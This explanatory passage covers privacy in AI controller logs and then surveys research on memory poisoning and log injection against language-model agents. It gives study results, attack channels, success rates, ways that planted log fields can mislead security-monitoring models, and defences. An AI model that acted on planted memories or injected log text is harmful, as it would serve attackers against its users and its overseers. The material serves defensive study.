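Somebody who reads a week of this invented home's heating log can work out when nobody was home, because the controller lowers the heater to 10 per cent when the last person leaves and raises it when somebody returns.

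| Day | Heater lowered to 10 per cent | Heater raised again |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 08:20 | 17:35 |
| Tuesday | 08:15 | 17:40 |
| Wednesday | 08:20 | 13:05 |
| Thursday | 08:25 | 17:30 |
| Friday | 08:20 | Sunday, 19:10 |

A burglar could use the command history to learn when the home is empty, an employer could check whether someone who called in sick stayed home, and a former partner could see that someone had gone away for the weekend. The history can reveal this even if the software stores no motion sensor or phone readings, because the commands already reflect those readings.

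Each extra week adds five rows to the log and makes repeated behavior easier to see. After one week, the early return on Wednesday could be a coincidence. After eight weeks with the same pattern, a reader can recognize a habit and predict next Wednesday's return. The ten minutes of history that a controller needs to choose its next command therefore expose little, while the two-month log kept beside it exposes a lot.

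Researchers have inferred whether people are at home from electricity use, a less direct signal than a controller's commands. Kleiminger, Beckel and colleagues (2013), in *Occupancy Detection from Electricity Consumption Data*, collected meter readings and true occupancy for five households over about eight months, and their programs detected occupancy with an accuracy above 80 per cent. For comparison, a program that always answers "occupied" scores 75 per cent in a home that is occupied 75 per cent of the time. If a controller reacts to people leaving, a reader can infer their absence from its commands without a trained program.

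Other controllers issue commands that are sensitive in themselves. AESIA gives the example of an AI system that delivers insulin, and suggests logging the time, type and amount of each dose, blood glucose before and after, interactions with other medicines, and changes in diet. Each field helps detect a dangerous dose, but together they form a medical record.

The hall's log also contains information about people. It lists operators' names beside their approvals, with the time and the reason. If one person hires the hall every Tuesday, the heating records for Tuesday evenings reveal information about that person to anyone who also has the booking calendar.

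### Extracting records from an agent's memory

A language-model agent can leak its history to outsiders even if nobody breaks into the log. Many agents store past requests and, when a new one arrives, look up the most similar ones to use as examples. These examples are added to the model's prompt, so a user can ask the model to repeat them.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on two agents, one that answers questions about hospital records and one that shops online, each with 200 stored requests from other users. The attack prompts asked for the stored requests and told the agent to return them through its normal output, such as the shop's search box. With 30 prompts, the researchers extracted 50 different requests from the hospital agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

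The attack obtained 25 per cent of the hospital agent's stored requests and 13 per cent of the shopping agent's. The hospital agent retrieved only four records per request and the shopping agent three, so thirty prompts could reach at most 120 and 90 records. The attack obtained 42 and 29 per cent of these maximums. Wang and colleagues also found that larger memories leaked more.

Both agents shared one memory among all their users. A separate memory for each user would stop one customer from reading another's requests in this way, but it would not help if an attacker took over the customer's account. The experiment covers only two agents, so the percentages are weak evidence of the leakage rate elsewhere.

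### The limits in data-protection law

The GDPR applies to information about an identifiable person, even if identifying them requires combining it with other data. It uses the term "controller" for the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. That organisation is called "the company" or "the managers" here, to avoid confusion with the AI controller that issues commands.

Three GDPR rules bear directly on a command history. Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose, and forbids keeping it in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs it.

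| Question | AI Act, for high-risk systems | GDPR, for personal data |
|---|---|---|
| What to record | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | Only what the purpose needs |
| How long to keep it | At least six months | No longer than the purpose needs |
| Whether to name people | Required for those who verify biometric matches | Only as far as the purpose needs |
| A person asks for deletion | No separate rule | Erase, unless an exception applies |

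The duties conflict less than the table may suggest, because Article 17 of the GDPR does not require erasure while EU or national law obliges the company to keep the data, or while anyone needs it for a legal claim.

Suppose a company uses a high-risk agent to rank job applicants, and a rejected applicant asks for erasure after three months. The company may keep the log entries that the AI Act requires, but that duty does not justify keeping her details in the agent's working history or in a list of future candidates. If she asks again after eight months, the Act's minimum retention period has passed, and the company needs another reason to refuse. The possibility that the data might be useful some day would not be enough. A pending discrimination claim would be, but it would normally justify keeping only the entries about that claim.

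It is less clear whether the GDPR can shorten the six months, since Articles 19 and 26 allow data-protection law to provide otherwise. On one reading, a company should delete personal details earlier if it can show that the log serves its purpose without them. On the other, the AI Act already establishes that six months are necessary, and only a specific rule elsewhere can change this. Regulators have not enforced either reading, because the duty does not yet apply. A company can avoid most of the problem by recording events without names, unless the log's purpose requires them.

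Existing practice gives some guidance on the maximum retention period. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, recommended in 2021 that organisations normally keep security logs of access and activity for six months to one year, and allowed up to three years in justified cases. Under AESIA's guide, somebody must also authorise and document any destruction of records, and records involved in legal proceedings must be kept until their deletion is authorised.

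The GDPR may change. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has agreed its position on a proposal to simplify data-protection rules.

### Recorders in cars and aircraft

Car and aircraft makers have dealt with the same conflict for decades, mostly by using recorders that overwrite old data. The AI Act applies to motor vehicles and civil aviation only in a limited way and relies on each sector's own laws, so those laws remain the relevant ones.

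| Recorder | What it stores | How much it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Car crash recorder, US rule | Speed, braking, throttle, seat belt, airbag timing | Five seconds before a crash and about a quarter of a second after impact, rising to 20 seconds before a crash |
| Automated lane-keeping, UN Regulation 157 | When the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or made an emergency manoeuvre | Guidance of 2,500 entries, or about six months of use |
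| Flight data recorder, US airline rule | The pilots' control inputs, the positions of the control surfaces, speed, altitude and many other values | The last 25 hours of operation |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Speech, radio and other cockpit sounds | Two hours on many older aircraft, 25 hours on newer large ones |

A vehicle's crash recorder continuously overwrites its readings and saves them only after a trigger, so an ordinary journey leaves no saved record. Under Part 563 of the US federal vehicle regulations, one trigger is a change in speed of at least 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds. If the front airbags deploy, the recorder must lock the memory so that a later event cannot overwrite it.

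Five seconds can be too short to show how a crash developed, for example when a driver approaches a junction too fast. In December 2024 the US road-safety agency NHTSA therefore issued a rule that extends the recording period to 20 seconds and raises the sampling rate from two readings a second to ten. This increases the number of speed readings from 11 to 201, though the record still covers only a brief part of a drive.

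EU Regulation 2019/2144 also forbids these recorders to store the last four digits of the vehicle identification number or anything else that could identify the individual vehicle or its owner. In the US, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee, and other people generally need consent, a court order or another ground listed in the act to retrieve it.

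Automated driving requires a different record because investigators may need to determine after a crash whether the person or the system was driving. The answer may depend on a handover request several minutes earlier. The recorder under UN Regulation 157 therefore stores short, timestamped events instead of dense measurements. When its memory is full, it overwrites the oldest entry first.

Germany limits how long a similar record can be kept. Under section 63a of its Road Traffic Act, a car with a highly automated driving function stores its position and the time when control passes between driver and system, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when the system has a technical fault. The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The AI Act instead makes six months the minimum for high-risk systems. The German law can require early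 deletion because someone usually notices an accident at once. Early deletion also matters because the stored positions reveal where people go.

Flight data recorders come closest to a command history. They store the position of the pilots' controls separately from the position of the control surfaces, so an investigator can distinguish a wrong command from one the aircraft did not carry out. The hall's log allows the same distinction by recording both the heater setting and the device's confirmation. After a serious accident, a US airline must preserve the recorded data for at least 60 days, and longer if investigators ask.

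Cockpit voice recorders capture private conversation, which is one reason pilots' unions resisted longer recordings. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely, but nobody stopped the voice recorder in time, so it overwrote the sound from the flight. The recorder's two-hour limit would have been enough in a crash, which would have cut the power and stopped the recording.

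EU rules now require 25 hours of cockpit audio on aeroplanes over 27 tonnes that received their first certificate of airworthiness since 2022. A US law of May 2024 requires the same on newly built airliners and, by 2030, on older ones. Limits on how the recordings can be used still give pilots some protection. US law bars accident investigators from publishing the audio, though they may release relevant parts of a transcript, and the aviation regulator may not use the recording to penalise a crew.

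An AI controller can use the same overwriting and lock, but a short window depends on a clear trigger. An accelerometer registers a collision, but there is no such signal when a software agent quietly copies a customer database, so its operator may need records from many months earlier.

### A court order that stopped deletion

A court can override a company's deletion schedule to preserve evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles in AI models. The newspaper wanted to examine ChatGPT's output for copies of its articles and argued that users who had obtained such copies might delete their chats.

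OpenAI normally removed a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered consumer accounts and much of the paid developer access, including users with no connection to the dispute. It did not affect customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI stored no logs of their conversations.

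OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, but district judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 26 June. In October the parties agreed to end the duty to preserve new data, and the court approved an end date of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved and continue preserving logs from accounts that the newspapers had linked to particular internet domains.

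The order was in force for about four and a half months, and it also affected chats that users had deleted before May. Deletion took up to 30 days, so a chat deleted in late April could still be on OpenAI's systems on 13 May and be kept despite the user's request.

In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99 per cent of them had nothing to do with the case and proposed searching for relevant ones instead. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Private conversations could therefore reach the plaintiffs even if the users had no part in the lawsuit, though a protective order restricts who may see them.

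The order also raised a legal problem for users in Europe, because the GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law, not an American order. The exception for legal claims might apply, since it does not specify where the claim must be brought. But it is much more doubtful that this exception could justify keeping millions of chats unrelated to the claim.

The case gives an organisation a practical reason to record less, because a court can order it to preserve and produce whatever it holds. A deletion policy protects only data already deleted.

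### Storing fingerprints instead of content

One way to reduce what a record exposes while keeping it auditable is to store only a fingerprint of each entry. A hall that does this holds no readable record of a group's meetings there, but if the group's treasurer keeps her own copy of the entries, she can later show that they are genuine. However, the hall can't investigate problems on its own, because nobody can work out from a fingerprint alone what went wrong.

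The fingerprint does not hide content that is easy to guess. The heater has 101 possible settings, from 0 to 100 per cent, and the fan has two, so there are 202 possible commands. An attacker can find the command without reversing the hash function, by computing the fingerprint of each possible command and comparing it with the stored one. This takes at most 202 attempts.

Adding temperatures to each entry helps less than one might expect. Suppose the indoor reading ranges from −10.0 to 35.0 °C and the outdoor reading from −20.0 to 40.0 °C, both in tenths of a degree.

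| What the fingerprint covers | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| Heater and fan | 101 × 2 = 202 |
| Heater, fan and indoor reading | 202 × 451 = 91,102 |
| Heater, fan and both readings | 91,102 × 601 = 54,752,302 |

A laptop that computes five million fingerprints a second can try all 55 million possibilities in 11 seconds. The time of the entry adds no protection if the attacker can infer it from the entry's place in the log. The hash chain adds none either, because the previous fingerprint used in each calculation is stored in the same log.

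An attacker may not need to guess the commands behind the fingerprints. If the software computes each command's fingerprint separately, "heater 10 per cent, fan off" has the same fingerprint every time. An attacker who sees one fingerprint repeated from 08:20 to 17:40 every weekday can infer when the home is empty.

Giving each entry in a Merkle tree its own salt, a string of random characters, prevents both attacks. A salt of 16 random bytes has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker without it cannot test any guess. An attacker who has the salt needs only the original 202 attempts, so the hall should store it with the readable entry, away from the fingerprint, and delete the salt and entry together.

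Using a single secret key for the whole log also stops outsiders from testing guesses about its entries, but whoever holds the key can still test guesses about every entry. The Spanish data-protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor explained in a 2019 paper on hash functions that whether a fingerprint protects a person depends on how many inputs are possible and what else the attacker has. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, generally treats fingerprints of personal data as personal data in its 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains. This matters for a log anchored in public, because nobody can withdraw a fingerprint from a public ledger.

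### Deleting the key instead of the entry

With encryption, the hall can keep entries readable for a time and then erase them without breaking the hash chain. The software encrypts each entry with its own key, stores the keys separately, and computes the chain over the encrypted text. To erase the 09:40 entry, it destroys that entry's key. The encrypted text remains, so every link in the chain still matches, but nobody can read the entry. *aiAuthZ* gets a similar result by erasing the encrypted text instead.

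At 32 bytes each, the keys for the hall's 262,800 entries from six months take up only about 8.4 megabytes. The managers could use fewer keys by assigning one to each day, which suits a fixed retention period, or one to each hirer, which suits requests for erasure. If an entry names two people, such as an approval that names both the operator and the hirer, the software should encrypt the names with different keys so that it can erase one and leave the other readable.

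Destroying a key does not erase a log entry if another copy of the key survives. The managers need to back up the keys, because otherwise a single disk failure would make the whole log unreadable. To erase an entry, they have to destroy the backup copy of its key as well. If they keep backups for 30 days, the entry remains recoverable for up to 30 days after the original key is destroyed.

Readable copies of the entry cause the same problem. The controller's working history may still contain it, a summary may paraphrase it, and an auditor may have saved it to a laptop. A monitor that lists everyone an agent has dealt with may keep the person's name long after the entry is deleted. Each store needs its own deletion rule, because erasing only the audit log does not fulfil a deletion request.

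The times of encrypted rows can still reveal people's routines. If the software writes an entry only when the heater setting changes, the home's log has rows at 08:20 and 17:40 on most weekdays, and a reader who cannot decrypt them can still guess when people leave and return. Writing one row of equal length every minute removes this clue but makes the log longer.

Nobody can prove to an outsider that every copy of an encryption key is gone, and encryption that resists attack today may be broken within thirty years. Austria's data-protection authority decided in 2018 that a company may answer an erasure request by permanently removing the link between the data and the person, provided nobody can restore it without disproportionate effort. Destroying every copy of a key could arguably meet that test, but for health records that will stay sensitive for a lifetime, deleting the encrypted text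 as well is safer.

### Redaction and access by role

Redaction removes the identifying part of an entry and leaves the rest. In the hall's 09:40 entry, the managers could take out the operator's name and keep the settings, temperatures and rule checks. If the software computed a separate salted fingerprint for each field, an auditor can still verify the fields that remain. If it computed only one fingerprint for the whole entry, any redaction looks like tampering.

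The remaining data may still identify somebody, because a reader with the duty rota can work out who approved an exception at 08:10 on a Thursday. Replacing the exact time with "morning" would make that harder, but the auditor could then no longer check that the approval came before the command. The managers have to decide for each field whether the audit or the person's privacy matters more.

Free text is much harder to redact than a table of settings, because people mention names, illnesses and employers anywhere in a conversation with an agent, and software that removes them will miss some. Suppose one in ten of 20 million conversations names a private person, and the software catches 99 per cent of those names. It would still miss 20,000. A person may also be recognisable from the details of a conversation that doesn't name them.

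Redaction can also remove evidence that an investigator needs later, such as a model's written reasoning. One compromise is to give readers the redacted version and keep the full version for a shorter period, encrypted with a key that two people must agree to use.

Role-based access leaves the content in place and restricts who may read it. The hall could divide its log like this.

| Role | What the person can read | For how long |
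|---|---|---|
| Operator | Commands, readings and current exceptions | The past week |
| Maintenance engineer | Readings, commands and device errors, without names | The heating season |
| Auditor | Every field of the entries under review | The duration of the audit |
| Hirer | Entries for the hours of their own booking | Until any dispute is over |

The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 asks organisations to protect logged information according to the purposes of its different users, such as developers, testers and service providers. According to VDE, the drafts also allow outsiders to receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and eventual deletion. An auditor's copy therefore needs its own deletion date.

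To enforce such roles, AESIA recommends recording who opened the log, with what permission, when and from where. This second log helps the managers find an employee who looks up a neighbour's bookings. It also shows the working habits of everyone who uses the system, so it needs a retention period too.

Access rules do not reduce the amount of data that exists. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account can read everything the administrator can, and managers can change who has access when they want to use the data in a new way. They could start a log to check the heater and later use it to count how often the caretaker arrives late. The GDPR restricts such a change of purpose, but the caretaker would have to find out about it before challenging it.

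## How can a stored history be used to manipulate a controller?

Access rules limit who can read a record, but an outsider may still influence what goes into it. This matters if an AI system later reads the record and acts on it. Security researchers use the term memory poisoning for planting a false or harmful entry in such a record.

Suppose the hall's managers replace their heating controller with a language-model agent that also reads booking emails and keeps notes. A hirer who likes a warm room falsely claims, in an otherwise ordinary email, that the managers have raised the target for evening bookings from 20 to 24 °C. The attack succeeds only if the agent writes the claim into its notes, the software retrieves the note before a later evening booking, and the agent then heats the hall to 24 °C.

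An attack's chance of success is the product of the rates at these three stages, each measured on the cases that passed the previous stage. If the agent stores 90 per cent of the attacker's claims, the software retrieves 80 per cent of those stored, and the agent acts on 50 per cent of those retrieved, the attack succeeds 36 per cent of the time. A study that reports only the first stage can make an attack look far more dangerous than it is.

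An agent without a memory would lose the email at the end of the session, and the hirer would have to send it again before each booking. A stored note can affect every later evening, including other people's bookings, and the agent treats it as already established. A hash chain would not help, because it shows that an entry is unchanged but cannot show that the entry is true.

### Four routes into an agent's memory

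Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four channels through which agents write to long-term memory.

| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The text itself |
| Standing policy | Anything the agent reads that seems worth keeping | The model's reading of a general instruction to save useful information |
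| Compaction | The context gets too long, or the session ends | The model that writes the summary |
| Procedure | The agent completes a task and saves the steps for reuse | The model's view of what worked |

They trace the danger to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, which give vague criteria for what to save and let a summary mix trusted and untrusted sources. The other five are in the surrounding software. For example, nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the save itself, and an agent that refines its own procedures treats every run without an error as confirmation of the whole procedure, including any harmful step.

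Dash and colleagues measured the effect with MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases. In each case, the agent does an ordinary task that involves a document, email or web page with planted content. The researchers then check the agent's memory and, in a new session, ask a related question to see whether the memory entry changes the agent's behaviour. They tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, with the same language model.

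| Average over the types of attack (per cent) | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stored the harmful entry | 34 | 67 |
| A stored entry affected the later session | 17 | 65 |
| Both happened (calculated from the two rates for each type) | 5 | 43 |

HERMES saves information more readily than OpenClaw. It also puts its saved notes into the system message at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves notes only when the agent calls a search tool. The two systems differed most on plausible false facts that contain no instruction. OpenClaw stored these 8 per cent of the time and HERMES 65 per cent. The same behaviour that helps an agent remember its user's preferences also helps an attacker. The rates could differ with another model, and in the email, Slack and web cases the planted text arrived as a block labelled as external data, not through a real tool.

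### What happens over many sessions

MPBench includes only one follow-up session, but an agent may carry out dozens of tasks after the attack. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built 155 runs of up to 60 sessions each, with tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. They added one harmful instruction to one tool result, then let the agent continue normally. They compared five memory systems, which are programs that store and retrieve an agent's notes.

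The table gives the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session, and the share of later tasks in which it did so. In the first two columns, each run covers one kind of work. In the last two, each run mixes all four kinds, and the memory already holds about 50 harmless conversations.

| Memory system | Runs affected, plain instruction (per cent) | Runs affected, instruction refined by automated search (per cent) | Runs affected, with earlier conversations (per cent) | Later tasks affected, with earlier conversations (per cent) |
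|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | 24.7 | 30.1 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 16.7 | 50.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 39.8 | 21.8 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 38.7 | 66.7 | 45.2 | 5.3 |

A low failure rate per task can mislead. In the Memora row, only about one later task in twenty went wrong, but nearly half of the runs included at least one failure.

Four of the five systems stored some form of the instruction in more than 95 per cent of runs, and the differences between systems arose mostly at retrieval. In one run with Graphiti, the system held an exact copy of the instruction but returned only extracted facts, which did not include it. Letta keeps a small core memory that is always in the model's context. In the mixed runs without earlier conversations, about 15 per cent of Letta's later tasks went wrong, and this rate persisted more than 30 sessions after the attack,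 while the other four systems' rates fell over time. With earlier conversations in the store, Letta's rate fell to zero, perhaps because existing notes affected what the system put in its core memory.

### Related and unrelated tasks

A planted entry does the most harm when the later task concerns the same subject. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested six current models with what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a false memory about the user stays dormant until a later conversation. The attacker planted the text through an outside document, without access to the memory or the later conversation. Half of the follow-up tasks related to the false memory.

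| Stage | Conversations, related (per cent) | Conversations, unrelated (per cent) | Agent tasks, related (per cent) | Agent tasks, unrelated (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software retrieved the entry | 90 to 95 | 3 to 8 | 94 to 98 | 13 to 18 |
| Model acted on a retrieved entry | 42 to 85 | 0 to 6 | 60 to 89 | 6 to 17 |
| Whole attack, including storage | 41 to 73.9 | 0 to 1 | 3 to 66 | 0 to 5 |

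When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8 per cent of the false memories about preferences and behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2 per cent. Sonnet stored only 6.5 per cent of the memories meant to change an agent's actions, which explains the low end of the range for related agent tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues measured retrieval and use separately, on memories they had placed in the store, and then combined the stages.

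The hall's agent would probably retrieve the false note about evening bookings when handling an evening booking, but not when answering a question about the cleaning rota. A manager who tests the agent with a few general questions could so find nothing wrong. To find a planted entry, the manager has to read the store or test the agent on the tasks that an attacker would want to influence.

### Why an early success rate fell

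Some of the alarm about memory poisoning comes from a 2025 attack called MINJA, in which an ordinary user plants entries in a shared memory by sending requests. Over 95 per cent of injections reportedly succeeded, and the attack reached its goal in over 70 per cent of cases on most datasets. In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack under more realistic conditions in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. Their agent answers questions about hospital patients, and the planted entries direct it to the wrong patient's records.

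The attack, which plants entries in the memory, succeeded 62 per cent of the time with GPT-4o-mini when the memory started empty. The rate fell to about 7 per cent when the memory started with six legitimate entries, two of them about the same patient. For each new question, the software retrieves the three stored requests with the most similar wording. When the memory started empty, the planted entries had no competition. When it started with legitimate entries, those about the patient were closer to the new question, because the planted ones also contained a second patient's number.

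The attack also succeeded more often when the software retrieved more entries. With four planted entries and six legitimate ones, the attack succeeded 6 per cent of the time when the software retrieved three entries, 20 per cent with five, and 38 per cent with ten. If the store held only those ten entries, retrieving ten would return all of them, so planted and legitimate entries would no longer compete for places. With a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, the agent accepted nearly all the planted entries but never acted on them when it also had legitimate examples and retrieved only three entries.

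Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be much harder in a hospital with millions of records. Their test used one pair of patients, one question and 50 wordings of the planted instruction, so it supports only the weaker conclusion that legitimate entries help against the attack when they resemble the later question more closely than the planted ones do.

An attacker who can predict the question can remove this advantage. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added plain false statements to a large store of chat history, phrased like the questions later used to test the agent. The false statements made up only 1.2 per cent of the store, yet the agent's accuracy fell from 85 to 30 per cent. Some wrong answers repeated a false statement, but others occurred because the planted entries pushed the genuine evidence out of the retrieved text. A count of successful attacks would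 miss this second kind of damage.

### Entries that outlast the window

A short window limits the damage from a false number better than the damage from a false claim in words. In the balancing-pole example from the linear theory, if someone makes one sensor reading too high by 1, the controller's estimate is wrong by 1.1 at the next step. Each further step multiplies the error by 0.4, so after five more steps it is about 0.01. The attacker has to keep falsifying readings to keep the controller wrong. With a plain window of ten readings, the false one disappears after ten steps.

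A false claim can outlast its deletion date if the agent repeats it as fact in a new note. Suppose the hall's agent deletes each note after 30 days and stores the claim about evening bookings on 1 March. On 20 March it heats an evening to 24 °C and notes that it used the usual evening target. The original note expires on 31 March, but the new one lasts until 19 April, and by then the agent may have written another. This resembles a controller that copies its own past commands, except that an outsider supplied the original claim.

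Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens by distinguishing the original planted entry from copies, meaning later entries that carry its content. With A-MEM and the plain instruction, 60 per cent of the later sessions that retrieved planted material retrieved only the original, 8 per cent only copies, and 32 per cent both. With the refined instruction, 63 per cent of such sessions retrieved at least one copy. They did not let the software save retrieved notes again after each session, so the copies came from what the agent did and wrote in response, or from the memory system rewriting its own entries.

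Summaries are another way for an entry to stay in the history, and they can lose the record of where it came from. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, describe how a suggestion on a web page can become a note about the user's own routine. They gave several models material from outside sources and asked them to write helpful memories, without asking them to track the source of each statement. On tasks from AgentDojo, 95.8 to 100 per cent of the memories presented outside material as the user's history, an established routine or a confirmed choice. On invented cases, one model's memories then led to an unauthorised high-risk action 93.3 per cent of the time.

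A repeated statement is more likely to survive summarising, because the summarising model treats it as important. In Dash and colleagues' tests, attacks that relied on this got harmful entries into memory 45 per cent of the time on OpenClaw and 85 per cent on HERMES. The hall's summary could therefore lose the operator's exception, which appears once, and keep a false target that appears in four emails.

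Each copy should inherit the origin and expiry date of the entry it came from. A summary that draws on several entries should take the earliest expiry date and the least trusted origin among them. This keeps the false target from being renewed each time it is copied, but accurate information from the same email expires on the same day.

Expiry can also help an attacker, because it removes the legitimate entries that compete with planted ones. After an agent deletes last season's notes, its store is closer to the empty one in which Sunil and colleagues found the attack worked best. The managers can avoid this by keeping entries they have checked themselves for longer than notes from emails.

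### Filters at writing and reading

The simplest defence is to check each entry before saving it. Filters that look for suspicious instructions are bad at catching false claims, because a false claim can be an ordinary sentence with nothing in the text to show that it is untrue. Karunanidhi's filter caught 83 per cent of planted instructions in a separate test, but it refused none of the 360 false statements. Of the four existing filters that Dash and colleagues tried, the best caught 68 per cent of attacks and flagged 1 per cent of harmless text. It caught 84 per cent of attacks with explicit instructions or triggers, but only 43 per cent of those without.

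A filter that also considers where an entry came from can do better. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested five memory agents that handle email and calendars, each with four language models. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98 per cent of the planted messages and acted on about 60 per cent. In the strictest version of their defence, AM-Sentry, a language model scores each candidate entry on seven points, such as its source and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. Ordinary code applies thresholds to the scores, and a second model looks for signs that the attacker has misled the first. A separate screen checks entries again when the software retrieves them.

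With both checks, fewer than 12 per cent of attacks succeeded on three of the models and 20 per cent succeeded on the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. The screen at retrieval mattered most for Llama, where the first check had missed 77 per cent of the planted entries. The defence typically lowered one agent's scores on questions and tasks from a simulated working week by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also needs up to two extra model calls for each saved entry, plus another at retrieval. Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who were unaware of the defence.

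Tests that use only attacks not adapted to a defence may overstate how well it works. Pulipaka and colleagues used optimised warnings in the prompt to stop models from saving memories from external documents. The models still saved what users directly asked them to, so the warnings interfered little with ordinary use. They cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored memories from such documents to 6.2 per cent, but an attack adapted to the warnings raised it to 64.6 per cent.

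A filter that relies on a model's confidence can reject harmless entries or accept planted ones. Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate entry a trust score that would decline with age. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, so the agent had no usable memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries with the highest possible score, and 54 of them were planted. The decline with age could do little in either test, because one store was empty and planted and genuine entries had the same score in the other.

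### Provenance and confirmation

Software can use provenance, the recorded origin of an entry, to rank retrieved entries. In Karunanidhi's system, an entry's score combines its similarity to the question with a bonus for a trusted source. With the original settings, the bonus could make up for a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The planted statements had gained 0.32 in similarity by imitating the question, so the defence made no measurable difference.

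A stronger setting subtracted 0.245 points from untrusted entries, while similarity could add at most 0.45. An untrusted entry's similarity therefore had to be about 0.54 higher (0.245 ÷ 0.45) to outrank a trusted entry. This stopped the planted statements, and accuracy rose from 32 to 70 per cent on a set where most untrusted entries were harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the software retrieved no needed entries for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4 per cent. In the hall, this setting would make the agent ignore genuine booking changes, because those arrive by email.

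Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted sources, though nobody has tested this in his system. If the hall's agent retrieves ten notes and at most two may come from emails, planted notes cannot push out the rest, and genuine emails can still appear.

Xu and colleagues' defence, PPMF, lets the agent read untrusted notes but restricts what those notes can authorise. The platform records the source of each note outside the text that the model writes, so writing in a note that the user approved it gives the note no authority. A summary gets no more authority than its least trusted source. Before a tool call, ordinary code checks whether the notes behind it have enough authority for the risk. Looking something up needs little authority, but a purchase or password change needs a confirmation that the user interface has recorded.

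In the tests, PPMF blocked every unauthorised high-risk action and still let confirmed actions run. This result depends on sources, confirmations and risks being labelled correctly, and PPMF does not cover attackers who persuade the user to confirm a harmful action. The user also has to approve each risky action that is based on outside information, and may stop reading the requests if they come too often.

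Systems that rely on provenance have the most difficulty with entries the agent has rewritten itself. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues that an entry's authority must stay tied to its true origin, because a web page restated in the agent's own words reads like a harmless memory. *MemLineage* (2026) signs each entry and keeps a graph of which entries the model derived from which others. Attacks succeeded in 6 of 6 cases without this defence and in 0 of 6 with it. Six cases are too few for a firm estimate, since a defence that let through 39 per cent of attacks would still stop all six about one time in twenty.

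People can also review entries before the agent uses them, but a reviewer has to know the truth to recognise a false fact. The hall's managers would notice a target they never set, but they would be less likely to notice a wrong phone number for the heating engineer. If the agent saves 40 notes a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the review takes 20 minutes a day. Checking only the notes that come from outside sources and could change a command would take much less time, but someone would have to define which notes those are.

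### Monitors and agents that read logs

An attacker without access to an agent's notes can still plant commands in a log that another AI system reads, if outsiders can influence that log. According to *LogJack* (2026), this is easy with cloud services because software that receives faulty input usually copies it into an error log. An agent that reads the log to repair the fault then reads the attacker's text along with the genuine error. In active-mode trials, Llama 3.3 70B carried out planted commands 86.2 per cent of the time. The paper also tested filters from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and one open-source filter, and the log format defeated all their checks on incoming text.

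Planted log entries can also mislead monitors, and this may hide an attack. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) examines language models that sort security alerts, and lists log fields that an outsider can fill in, such as a browser name or the user name in a login attempt. An attacker can use such a field to claim authority falsely or imitate the system's own output. Simple orders to ignore earlier instructions no longer work on current models.

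The same risk applies to a monitor that keeps only a few bits. The hall's fan monitor can't store a persuasive sentence, but a forged approval would set the monitor's bit to 0 and let the controller switch off the fan after an alarm. The monitor should therefore accept approvals only from the operator's own login, not from any entry that contains the word "approved".

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends separating the log fields that the service provider writes from those that a client can fill in. Ordinary code should match events using the provider's fields. Before a model sees the client's text, the software should shorten it, neutralise special characters, mark where it begins and ends, and tell the model to treat it as data. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which planted data steered agents into compromising the systems they managed. It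 reports that a similar method of cleaning operational data blocked these attacks without reducing normal performance.

As with redaction, the full text should stay somewhere an investigator can read it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests keeping identifiers, fingerprints and labels in the main records, with pointers to the full content. This is mainly a way to save storage, but it also keeps untrusted text away from a model that needs only the labels.

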